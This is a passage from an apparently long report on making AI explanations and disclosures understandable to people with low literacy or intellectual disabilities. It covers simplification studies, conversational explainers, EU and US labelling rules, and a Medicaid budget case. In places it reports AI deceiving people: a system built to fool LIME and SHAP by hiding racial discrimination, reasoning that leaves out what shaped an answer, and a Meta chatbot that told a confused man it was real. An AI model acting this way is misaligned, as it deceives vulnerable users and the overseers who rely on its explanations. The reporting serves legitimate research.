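Different formulas also give different scores for the same text. Mac and colleagues used the SMOG formula, which counts words of three or more syllables, and they cite research showing that Flesch-Kincaid can rate a text two or three grades too low. Scores can also vary from one online calculator to the next.

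A readability score is therefore best used as a warning. A bank can tell from the score alone that a refusal letter at grade 16 will be too hard for many customers, but a letter at grade 4 still needs testing on readers. In a trial by Ayre (2024), 211 people who write health information used either an editing tool or their usual methods, and the tool helped them produce texts at a lower grade level. This is useful to writers, but the Australian trial shows that a lower grade doesn't guarantee better understanding.

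### What the short version leaves out

The plain version of the bank's message doesn't mention that a model was involved. This makes it easier to read, but a customer who doesn't know that a computer assessed her may not realise that she has any rights over automated decisions. The plain version also calls credit use the main reason, while the original gave it only as a reason, so the writer would have to check that this was true.

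Both versions leave out the numbers. A credit utilisation ratio is the amount someone owes divided by the amount they are allowed to borrow. Suppose the bank's records show that the customer owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit, a ratio of 90%. If her limit is really $5,000, the true ratio is 18%. She might sense from "You use most of the credit you have" that something is wrong, but she couldn't tell the bank which figure to correct.

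A fuller version could read: "A computer helped us decide. It used records that show you owe $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit. That is the main reason we said no. If the figures are wrong, ring us by 3 May." This has 38 words instead of 16, but its reading grade is only about 2, counting each number as one short word. The formula uses averages, so it doesn't penalise the extra length. A poor reader has more to get through, but here the added words give them two figures to check, a deadline and something to do.

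Writers have to make the same choices in consent forms. Feinberg and colleagues simplified the section on the purpose of the cancer study, cutting it from 416 words to 203. They dropped an explanation of how cancer cells use a molecule called glutamine, which few patients would miss. They also dropped a sentence saying that patients would have a biopsy and two scans. Many patients would want to know that, though it could appear elsewhere in the form. They added a plain statement that doctors had not used the two drugs together for this disease before, which the original only implied.

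The American trial suggests that a form can be cut too far. Among people who read the three-page form, 14.5% wanted more information about what the study involved, compared with 2.9% of those who read the original. The medium form, which was more than half as long as the original, worked best. A refusal letter is much shorter than a consent form, so the trial can't establish its ideal length, but it suggests that a bank should compare several lengths instead of assuming that the shortest will work best.

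One compromise is to put a short summary on top of the full letter. Emanuel and colleagues point to earlier research in which people who got a summary with a consent form routinely ignored the rest. A bank that did this would need to include the right to a review and the deadline in the summary, because many customers won't read further.

Simplifying a text can also change how it addresses the reader. *Easy read health information for people with intellectual disabilities* (Buell, Pounds and colleagues, 2024) compared five Easy Read health texts with the standard versions and found that the Easy Read ones often used less empowering and less inclusive language. Some studies in the 2026 review also found Easy Read material that was incomplete or mainly aimed at getting people to comply. For example, a simplified refusal letter might replace "You can ask us to look at this again" with "You need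 to save more money", which is also short and easy to read but leaves out the fact that the customer can object.

### Does weak evidence mean that Easy Read fails?

Nobody has shown that Easy Read is useless. Most of the studies were too small to detect a benefit, and the best trial didn't compare Easy Read with an ordinary leaflet. Many of the texts were also too hard to be a fair test of the idea. The lack of good evidence after 20 years is disappointing, but it is as much a criticism of the research as of the format.

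They can also point out that people with intellectual disabilities helped create Easy Read and often ask for it. This deserves some weight, because a customer who gets a letter designed for her may feel that the bank expects her to take part in the decision and may be more willing to open it. People who cannot read standard letters also have little to lose from a simpler one if it includes the same rights and deadlines.

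But people can like a format without understanding the information in it, and not everyone likes Easy Read. Three studies in the 2026 review reported that some people lost interest in it, and participants in one of those studies thought it should be thrown away.

The evidence supports offering Easy Read as an option, but a bank shouldn't treat sending it as proof that a customer understood. A useful trial would randomly give people with intellectual disabilities either an ordinary refusal letter or an Easy Read version with a reading age of about eight, and let half of each group read it with a support person. Some letters would contain a wrong balance or address. The researchers would count how many people spotted the error and could say what to do about it. They could test a letter simplified by AI in the same way.

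## Can an AI system simplify or talk through its own explanation?

AI systems can make hard text easier to read, and in two studies adults who read the easier version answered more questions correctly. The tests with people who have an intellectual disability are much smaller. Conversation has worked less well, and in one experiment people who discussed loan decisions with a chatbot rarely overruled its mistakes. Neither simpler text nor a chatbot helps much if the original explanation is wrong.

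### One decision, many letters

A bank that writes a single refusal letter has to choose between a two-line version and a longer one with the figures. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write both in seconds. It could also read the short version aloud to a man with dyslexia, translate the long one for an engineer who has just moved to the country, and explain what "balance" means when an applicant asks. By contrast, Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues describe adapting texts into Easy Read by hand as slow, costly and difficult to scale up.

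Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose design principles based partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They want AI systems to explain things in a dialogue that suits the listener's background. Explainable AI usually answers "How did the algorithm decide?", but they think users also need an answer to "Why does this make sense?"

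The second question is reasonable for a nurse deciding whether to follow a suggested dose. It is riskier for a refused applicant, because a language model can generate a plausible justification for almost any refusal, even a mistaken one. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem.

### Where errors enter

The chatbot that discusses loan applications is usually separate from the system that scores them, so it may have only the information the bank gives it. This table uses the example of the applicant with $4,000 in her account and shows an invented error at each step.

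| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The scoring system uses her balance of $4,000. | The bank's records show $400. |
| Technical explanation | A second program works out which fact counted most. | It names her balance, but her postcode counted more. |
| Simple text | A language model writes, "You did not have enough money in your account." | It writes, "You do not earn enough." |
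| Conversation | She asks if $14,000 will be enough next year, and the chatbot replies that the bank can't promise this. | The chatbot replies, "Yes." |

A bank employee can find errors introduced by the simplification by comparing the simple text with the technical explanation. But if the technical explanation is wrong about how the scoring system works, a simple text that matches it can still mislead the customer. Someone has to test the scoring system to find that error.

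Better writing therefore can't make up for errors in the technical explanation. If that explanation gives the right reason for 80 customers in 100, and the language model restates it correctly 95% of the time, about 76 customers get the right reason. A flawless language model would raise that only to 80.

Software can do some of the comparing. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google had one AI model rewrite texts and another check the results. The checker split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the new version and gave penalty points for errors, such as two for a missing claim and four for an invented falsehood. The team adjusted the instructions over 824 rounds, looking for the best balance between easy reading and few errors. A bank could use a similar checker to catch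 a simplified letter that left out the appeal deadline, but the checker would pass a faithful summary of a false explanation.

### When the explanation misreports the system

The common techniques LIME and SHAP estimate which facts mattered in a decision by altering the facts of a case and recording how the output changes. Some of the altered cases are unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building a system that judged real people by race but switched to a rule based on a harmless fact when it detected an artificial case. The techniques often ranked the harmless fact as the most important one. Few lenders would cheat so deliberately, but a letter based on such an explanation could be clear and still leave out the real reason.

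Sometimes a language model both makes a decision and explains it, for example when an employer uses one to sort CVs. The explanation is more text from the same model and may not match the calculation behind the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation was not necessarily a more accurate one.

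*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. Internally, it had actually done two calculations at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit.

These tests show that a model can give a clear and sensible account of a calculation it didn't perform. They don't give an error rate for today's chatbots, because newer models have replaced all the ones tested and the tasks were quizzes and sums, not CVs.

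Asking again with one fact changed is more reliable, as an autistic participant in the study of chatbot advice suggested. A chatbot can run such checks during a conversation if its makers connect it to the system it is explaining. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbot this kind of access to a model that predicts bike rentals. A bank's chatbot could test a balance of $14,000 in the same way instead of guessing, although the result would hold only for today's scoring system.

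### Simplified text for people with intellectual disabilities

In their study of children with a mild intellectual disability, Weijers and colleagues compared simplified texts from two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the results depended on who or what judged them. GPT-4o scored higher on all the automatic measures, but Llama 3 scored slightly higher when another language model rated the texts. Human judges preferred GPT-4o for structure, simplicity and trust, and Llama 3 for friendliness.

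In the part of the study with children, the researchers compared a GPT-4o chat with Google search. Personalisation and continuity helped keep the children interested. They also found the chat's language easy, which suggests that a chatbot can use simple enough words. But they weren't trying to understand a decision about themselves, so this isn't evidence that a chatbot can explain a decision such as a refusal.

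*MTCAI* (2026) describes a tool that simplifies the summaries patients receive after seeing a doctor, bringing them to about the reading level of a seven- or eight-year-old. Five adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities reviewed original and simplified summaries. All five preferred the simplified ones, and the researchers observed that they understood these better. A test with five people can reveal obvious problems with a tool, but it is too small to show how much the tool helps.

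A slightly older experiment better compares AI with human writers. Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, tested 18 adults with intellectual disabilities in Austria and 18 adults without. Everyone read 12 German texts on a tablet. Some texts were originals, trained experts had simplified others, and an AI program had simplified the rest.

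The participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the other group. They did best with the experts' versions and worst with the originals, but the differences were small. They also rated the AI versions slightly easier than the originals. The other group did not find the AI versions easier than the originals, and their answers suggest the AI versions may have been a little harder.

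The program also deleted information that readers needed to answer nine of the 48 questions about the AI versions, so the researchers dropped those questions. In a refusal letter, the missing information could be the deadline for an appeal. Dropping the questions was a fair way to test the program's wording, but the scores therefore don't count omissions, which are among the worst faults a simplified letter can have.

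The program was much weaker than current language models, and Säuberli and colleagues expected newer models to do better. Later tests should still count omissions as failures.

### Larger tests with other adults

Guidroz and colleagues tested their system, which uses Google's Gemini 1.5 to simplify texts, on 4,563 adults in the United States. Participants read original or simplified texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified ones. Each question had five options, so if people who didn't know the answer guessed at random, the share who knew it rose from about 30% to 35%. The gain in correct answers was 14.6 percentage points for medical research papers, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. A bank's letter is closer to the finance and law texts, where simplifying helped less.

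Readers of the simplified text also felt surer of their answers, including in some subjects where their scores had not clearly improved.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger gain. The researchers wrote a realistic hospital letter, had GPT-4 rewrite it, and used the result uncorrected. Among 341 Italian adults recruited online, the median quiz score was 4 out of 5 with the AI version and 2 with the original. The researchers assigned the versions by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is less reliable than random assignment but unlikely to explain such a large difference. About a quarter of each group didn't finish the quiz.

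The AI-rewritten letter helped people with no healthcare background most. Their median score rose from 1 to 3.5, while the median for people with such a background rose from 3 to 4. Education made no clear difference among readers of the original letter, perhaps because nearly everyone found it too hard. But among readers of the AI version, graduates scored higher than people who had left after middle school. An easier letter may therefore help most people but also reveal differences by education that don't show up with a harder one.

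The rewrite also didn't clearly help people find the date of their follow-up appointment. An appeal deadline is a similar detail, so a bank would need to test separately whether customers can find it.

These studies provide little evidence about the weakest readers. Guidroz and colleagues accepted only people whose main language was English. *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, a trial of medical research summaries, required participants to have an English reading proficiency of at least 7 out of 10.

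#### What automatic scores miss

The AI letter was no easier to read than the original, according to the readability formula that Bert and colleagues used. A developer who relied on the formula would have rejected the AI letter, even though it doubled the median score. The score may have risen because GPT-4 had reorganised the letter and explained its terms, which such formulas don't measure.

The result was similar for doctors' letters to colleagues. In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, the AI versions improved significantly on only one readability score. But 15 patient representatives rated their own understanding of the diagnosis at 4.4 out of 5 with the AI version and 2.6 with the original, according to a later review, *Large language models and artificial intelligence*.

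Readability scores can also improve with a simple request. In *AI-generated explanations in kidney transplantation*, nearly half of the AI's first explanations required college-level reading, but none did after the researchers asked for an eighth-grade level or lower. However, *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that language models improved readability scores but had difficulty reaching the sixth-grade level recommended for patients. Most of the models in that review are now out of date.

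### Does a conversation explain better than a page?

In one experiment, an AI system talked people through its explanations by answering questions from a ready-made list. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues asked people to predict how a model would classify strangers' incomes (*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, 2024). One group read a report containing every explanation. The other group clicked on questions, such as what would happen if one fact changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window.

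The chat group was better at predicting the model's output. A randomly chosen chat user would have outscored a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time. However, the two groups rated their own understanding about equally. The analysis covered only 107 of the 200 people recruited, partly because the researchers removed anyone who seemed inattentive or who gave an irrelevant fact as a reason. Some of those people may have just been confused.

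The participants who understood the model best asked more questions, especially about the effect of changing one fact at a time. But participants rated the answers to those questions the least useful. A bank that kept only the highest-rated questions might therefore remove the ones that most help customers understand the model.

A chatbot that can discuss anything has not done as well. Kruschel and colleagues gave 42 professionals a deliberately flawed model of bike rentals and either a GPT-style chatbot or a page of fixed questions and answers. Participants practised with this help, then took a test without it. The chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and found 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group.

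Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change this result much. But with so few people, the data are consistent with the chatbot group scoring anywhere from about 10 points lower to 15 points higher on knowledge of the model. Participants also made only modest use of the help. Every group had some form of it, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

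#### Following a chatbot into a mistake

The most worrying evidence comes from loan decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people acted as lenders. They judged ten applications alone, then could change their decisions after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Three others could also explore explanations: one on a dashboard, one through a chatbot with menus and one by typing questions to a chatbot powered by GPT-4. The table leaves out a fifth group, whose menu chatbot also referred to participants' own reasons and whose results were similar to those of the ordinary menu chatbot group.

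| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Dropped a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

The differences in correct decisions could be due to chance. But people with any kind of explanation were much more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong, and the GPT-4 group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. The GPT-4 group spent nearly three times as long on the task as people who saw only the advice, but made about as many correct decisions.

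The GPT-4 group also understood the AI's reasons less well than the other groups with explanations. To measure understanding, He and colleagues compared the three facts each participant thought most important with SHAP's ranking. Someone could score badly just by disagreeing with the AI, but this group agreed with it very often, so disagreement probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers suspect that fluent answers made people feel they understood more than they did. Tiredness after an hour of typing could also explain the result. The group's results need repeating because the researchers added it after registering their plans for the experiment.

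According to the abstract, the conversational version led to higher trust and better understanding than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. The GPT-4 group's behaviour changed, but their trust ratings were, if anything, slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations.

Participants in this experiment judged strangers, but the loan applicant knows her own balance, so she might be harder to talk out of a complaint about it.

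#### Having to ask

A chatbot helps most if the customer knows what to ask. The children in the study by Weijers and colleagues struggled with this, and adults who discussed an Austrian employment system asked many of their questions only after an interviewer gave them a list. Ready-made questions would help both groups. A bank could offer a few large buttons, each with a recording, for questions such as "What did you know about me?", "What if that is wrong?" and "Can a person look at this again?" These help the customer object to the decision, while "How can I improve my score?" takes for granted that the bank was right.

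### Who checks the text when the reader can't?

Someone who needs the simple version usually can't compare it with the original, so another person has to. Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Readability Metrics*, studied what experienced reviewers find. Five people who write plain language for American disability organisations went through 12 documents that GPT-4o had simplified. They found:

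- undefined technical terms in 11 documents, 54 terms in all
- inaccuracies in five
- an unsuitable structure in four
- missing information in three

One document gave the legal definition of a type of murder in which someone kills through an extremely dangerous act. The AI version, "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more", is easy to read but doesn't describe that type of murder.

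Not every problem was a clear error, as the reviewers valued completeness highly. At two of their three organisations, the staff's own simplified documents had average reading grades of 13.3 and 11.1, well above most targets for plain language. Defining all 54 terms would have made the AI texts longer. The study shows that expert review catches false and missing information, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test readers with disabilities, so it doesn't show how much more readers would understand after the corrections.

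Review also takes time. One participant said some documents took five or six attempts with an AI tool, and one organisation stopped using AI for this work because checking the output took more effort than the AI saved.

AI-generated Easy Read has similar problems. Seeger (2026), in *ChatGPT und Leichte Sprache im Französischen*, found that most of ChatGPT's French Easy Read texts contained no errors, but all lacked information and explanations. LV Selbsthilfe Berlin (2025), a German self-help organisation, advises always having AI-generated Easy Read checked by a group that includes people with learning difficulties.

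Different checkers catch different errors. A test reader with an intellectual disability can tell the bank that the word "balance" is confusing, but not that the amount is wrong. An employee can check the amount by comparing the letter with the customer's records. Only someone who can test the scoring system can find out whether the customer's balance was actually the reason for the decision. A support person at home can do little of this without the full letter, so the bank should send it with the simple one.

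A bank is unlikely to have three people read every letter. If it refused 10,000 people a month and spent five minutes checking each letter, it would need about five full-time staff. Instead, it could have people write and test a standard paragraph for each common reason, and let ordinary software fill in the amounts, deadlines and rights from its records. The language model would then only read the letter aloud, explain words and answer questions. The letters would be less personal, but reviewers could check every sentence in advance.

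Reviewers can't check a live conversation in advance, so the customer needs a copy of it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about claiming a reduced fare. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the conversation. A customer who hears a wrong answer over the phone and can't write it down would have no such record.

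## Does being told that something is AI protect people?

A disclosure is easier to understand than an explanation, because people only have to grasp that they are dealing with a machine or looking at something a machine made. In one experiment, nearly everyone who saw a message labeled as AI-written believed the label, but it didn't change what they thought of the message. People who are confused or new to AI may also miss a disclosure, or read it without understanding it.

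### A chat with "Big sis Billie"

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a Facebook Messenger chatbot that he thought was a young woman. Meta, Facebook's owner, had created the chatbot. He fell in the dark on his way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a report for the news agency Reuters, tells his story using interviews with his family and a transcript of the chat.

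Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017, and his family said he never regained his mental focus. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening.

The chat carried two notices. One, at the top, read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The other was the letters "AI" in small type under the chatbot's name. A blue tick, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the chatbot's picture.

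Wongbandue asked the chatbot several times whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. Meta's internal rules, more than 200 pages long, put no limits on chatbots claiming to be real or suggesting meetings. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that the company's chatbots were still doing both.

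#### What the notices had to do

A notice can protect someone only if they see it, understand it, remember it as the chat goes on, and act on it. Nobody can know which step failed for Wongbandue, but the chat made every step harder than necessary.

He may never have read the notice at the top, since it soon disappeared. Even if he did, "Messages are generated by AI" could mean that Billie was a real woman who used software to write her messages. The blue tick and the chatbot's own answers also suggested that she was real. Someone who remembered the notice would still have had to trust it over a friendly chatbot that had just claimed to be a person.

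Members of his family understood the same screen differently. When they opened his phone the day after his fall, his daughter recognised the chatbot at once and said, "Mom, it's an AI." His wife, a retired hospital worker, replied, "It's a what?", so she would not have understood an "AI" label.

Before he left, his family tried to talk him out of the trip, hid his phone and called the police because they suspected that someone was trying to rob him. The one person who would have understood the label hadn't seen the private chat, so the label did not reach the people best placed to help him.

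His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. That is plausible but can't be checked. A single case also can't show how often people mistake chatbots for humans, or how many of them a better notice would stop.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the rules on such notices. It imposes four duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out. Under the Act, the provider develops a system and the deployer uses it.

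| What people meet | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents | Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI-made or AI-altered pictures, video, sound and text | Provider | Add a mark that software can detect | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
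| Systems that read emotions or sort people by their bodies | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to them | 2 August 2026 |
| Deepfakes, and text that informs the public about matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered them | 2 August 2026 |

All four duties now apply, with some exceptions, such as for police work. One technical part, the rules on making different watermark detectors work together, does not start until 2 February 2027, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

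The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they give more weight to people with disabilities than the average-reader standard in data protection law does. Under the guidelines, a notice is clear only if the person concerned can notice it, understand it easily and access it, so one that is easy to miss, such as a notice buried in the terms of use, does not qualify.

One prominent notice that a chatbot is AI, shown before the first exchange, will usually be enough. However, the European Commission expects repeated reminders where a chatbot deals with older people, people with disabilities or people with lower literacy. It expects the same in areas where people are more likely to be misled, including financial advice and complaints. A bank whose chatbot discusses refused loans would therefore probably have to remind customers during the chat.

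Under the guidelines, providers must also design a chatbot to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. Wongbandue asked repeatedly, and he had told the chatbot that he'd had a stroke and was confused. A chatbot that followed this guidance would have had several chances to correct him. However, he lived outside the EU, and Article 50 didn't yet apply.

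#### When AI is "obvious"

A provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission tells providers to expect less of this average person if older people, children or people with disabilities are likely to be in the audience. If the general public can use a chatbot and some vulnerable users would be less likely to realise it is AI, the provider can't skip the notice.

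The wording of the notice is harder to get right. The Commission rejects "assistant" on its own as too vague and "this system uses LLMs" as too technical. Its own examples include "You are interacting with an AI system", which would not have helped Wongbandue's wife. A notice that reads "This is a computer program. There is no person here" requires no knowledge of AI, but a company would have to test whether people understand it better.

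#### What the refused applicant would be told

Article 50 does little for someone whose loan application an AI system has scored. The chatbot duty covers only systems that people deal with directly, and the Commission excludes background systems that merely help staff decide. The applicant would have to learn about the scoring system through a separate disclosure, which the Act requires from December 2027. The bank probably doesn't have to label a refusal letter written by AI either, because a private letter doesn't inform the public. The AI company has to put a mark in the text that software can detect but the applicant can't see.

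### New York's three-hour reminder

Since 5 November 2025, New York has regulated AI companions, which are chatbots designed to keep people company. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are "not communicating with a human". The notice must come at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes in *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* that the law does not cover systems businesses use solely for customer service, so it would not apply to the bank's chatbot.

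The required message has an advantage over the word "AI", because people know what a human is even if they have never heard of a language model. Negative sentences can be harder to follow, so "This is a machine" might work even better for some people with an intellectual disability.

The timing is less convincing. All of Wongbandue's conversations with Big sis Billie came to about a thousand words, which most people could read in five minutes. Unless he spent hours at a time on his replies, a three-hour timer would never have gone off. The notice at the start of each day might have helped, but only if it stayed on the screen. A reminder would suit short chats better if it were triggered by events, such as the user asking whether the chatbot is real, or either side suggesting a meeting or mentioning money.

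By contrast, *California SB-243* requires the operator to give notice only if a "reasonable person" would mistake the chatbot for a human. A man with dementia could make that mistake when a reasonable person would not, and the rule would not require the operator to notify him. The state also requires reminders every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are children.

### What labels change

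Labels on text, pictures and video work less directly than a chatbot notice. They show how the content was made, and people have to decide what to conclude from that.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether people respond differently to a message when they are told that AI wrote it. Participants saw a message about a public policy with a label naming AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far the message changed people's views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. This held across ages, levels of education and levels of experience with AI.

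This result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because a reader who believes the label may still have no reason to change her mind. A good argument for a policy is no worse because a machine wrote it. Wongbandue's situation was different, because if Billie was a machine, there was nobody to visit. Disclosure is therefore likely to matter most when a decision depends on whether a real person is involved. An experiment on policy messages can't show how people would respond in those cases.

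*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a nationally representative sample of UK adults thought content was less accurate if it had an AI label. The labels had limited effects on people's interest in the content, their support for the policy it described or their general concern about misinformation.

The two experiments had different results on accuracy, perhaps because they used different messages or label wording. In both, labels did little to change people's views on the policy itself. Earlier findings were also mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a paper on AI labels for pictures, describes one study in which labels made news seem less trustworthy and another in which they had no significant effect on credibility or on people's intention to share. In a third study, every label design persuaded people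 that AI had made or edited the content. How much people trusted the label depended on its design, but none of the designs changed how much they engaged with the content.

Finding the same pattern at every level of education is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about people who read poorly, since schooling is only a rough guide to literacy. Someone scrolling through videos may also pay less attention than a participant in an experiment, and not see the label at all.

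### How labels can mislead

An AI label can make people doubt true information. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* cites three earlier studies in which people rated the same text as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI. A correct flood warning with an AI label might therefore persuade fewer people to leave their homes. The AI Act avoids this in some cases by not requiring a label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission gives the example of public safety warnings approved by an official.

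A label's wording can wrongly imply that content is meant to mislead. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people correctly understood "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" as describing how someone made the content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Either of the last two labels would give the wrong impression of a cartoon about diabetes that a charity made with AI.

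People may also trust whatever has no label. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme that advised on the EU's labelling rules, warned that a missing label could lead people to believe that a human had made the content. If AI made 200 out of 1,000 pictures and 120 of those were labelled, 880 pictures would have no label, and AI would have made 80 of them, or about 9%. Someone who assumed that an unlabelled picture was human-made would usually be right, and more often than if there were no labels, when 20% of the pictures would be AI-made. But the 80 are likely to include the ones that matter most, because fraudsters have a strong motive to leave the label off.

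Human-made pictures and messages can be fraudulent too. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of Reuters articles from The Pulitzer Prizes, includes the case of Mike Lavery, a former Canadian army officer who lost C$40,000 in a cryptocurrency scam. Someone had hijacked a former colleague's Facebook account, and Lavery thought he was talking to a trusted friend. If a human typed the messages, even a perfect AI labelling system would not have helped him, and the lack of a label could have made the messages look safer.

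Checks on advertisers' identities don't depend on the reader noticing anything. After Taiwan made platforms verify advertisers, its digital ministry reported a 96% fall in the rate of investment scam adverts. The government had also started scanning adverts with its own AI system and taking reports from the public, so the whole fall can't be attributed to verification. Meta's own tests in places with such rules found an immediate fall of up to 29%, and the company's documents show that many of the blocked adverts ran in other countries instead.

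A company can even treat a disclaimer as permission to produce false content. Meta's internal rules allowed its AI to produce a false article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a note saying the claim was untrue. A reader who misses the note or can't read it gets only the false claim.

### Can an icon do the job?

A symbol could help people who can't read a written label, if they know what it means. In June 2026 the EU released free icons for labelling deepfakes and other AI content, along with a voluntary code of practice on how companies should use them. In the code's first draft, the European Commission (2025) asked for eye-tracking studies, experiments and focus groups, and for views on an audio-only version of the icon. In the second draft, the European Commission (2026) included rough designs that the drafters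 would "preferably test" before release, but AlgoSoc had called user tests before deployment essential.

The advice that came with the icons is sensible. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that companies should make an icon clearly visible when a person first sees the content, write any label in plain language and, where possible, make it readable by assistive technology such as screen readers. Using an icon doesn't by itself prove that a company has complied with the law.

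People still have to learn what an icon means, and they can misread it, as the health workers in India misread the pictures in the jaundice app. Adding a spoken label might not help everyone either, given how people with an intellectual disability responded to combined light and sound in the driverless car experiment.

The second draft also proposed eventually letting people open an icon to see what AI had changed in a picture. The drafters thought this detail could increase trust. It would help a support person, but someone with low literacy would have to know that the icon opens and then read what appears.

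Researchers could test whether an icon works for these groups by showing it to people with low literacy, dementia or an intellectual disability, on a mix of real and AI-made videos, and asking each person to say in their own words what it means. They could then show a labelled video of a famous person recommending an investment and ask what the viewer would do next. For a chatbot, they would need to ask again after twenty minutes of friendly conversation, and have the chatbot suggest meeting at some point.

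## Do people who receive an explanation challenge wrong decisions?

Most people who receive an explanation don't challenge wrong decisions. Older and disabled Americans with private Medicare plans, or their doctors, appeal only about one refusal in nine. In two of the best-documented cases of automated benefit errors, in Idaho and Australia, the errors ended only after lawyers took the government to court. One claimant who won still didn't know how the government had calculated her debt.

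### A budget cut in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with intellectual and other developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor interviews the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and records how much help they need with tasks such as eating and dressing. A spreadsheet turns the answers into an annual budget. It was a set of formulas that a state employee had derived from past spending, not AI in the modern sense. For one woman, the spreadsheet started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements and made other adjustments.

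Some budgets fell sharply from July 2011. In *AI in Government*, Eppink (2023) told a US Senate committee about several legal clients who were affected. Christie Mathwig's budget fell by 21%. She lived in an area with wildfires and winter storms, and stood to lose the 24-hour help she needed to take her medicine or leave home in an emergency. Another client's budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. When Eppink asked how the state had reached these figures, its lawyers said the system was a "trade secret".

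#### A notice that a judge couldn't follow

The clients sued, and in 2012 the state asked the court to approve the notice it wanted to send people about their budgets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) reproduces much of the notice. The notice gave the new budget and explained in general terms that a formula had produced it. The state attached the person's spreadsheet, their completed questionnaire, a blank questionnaire and a cover sheet. Neither the notice nor the attachments explained what had changed since the year before.

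The cover sheet did explain one rule with an example. If the formula's estimate differed from last year's budget by more than 25%, the state would use a higher or lower figure instead. The table shows the example's three cases, with the change calculated from the other figures.

| Last year's budget | Formula's estimate | New budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
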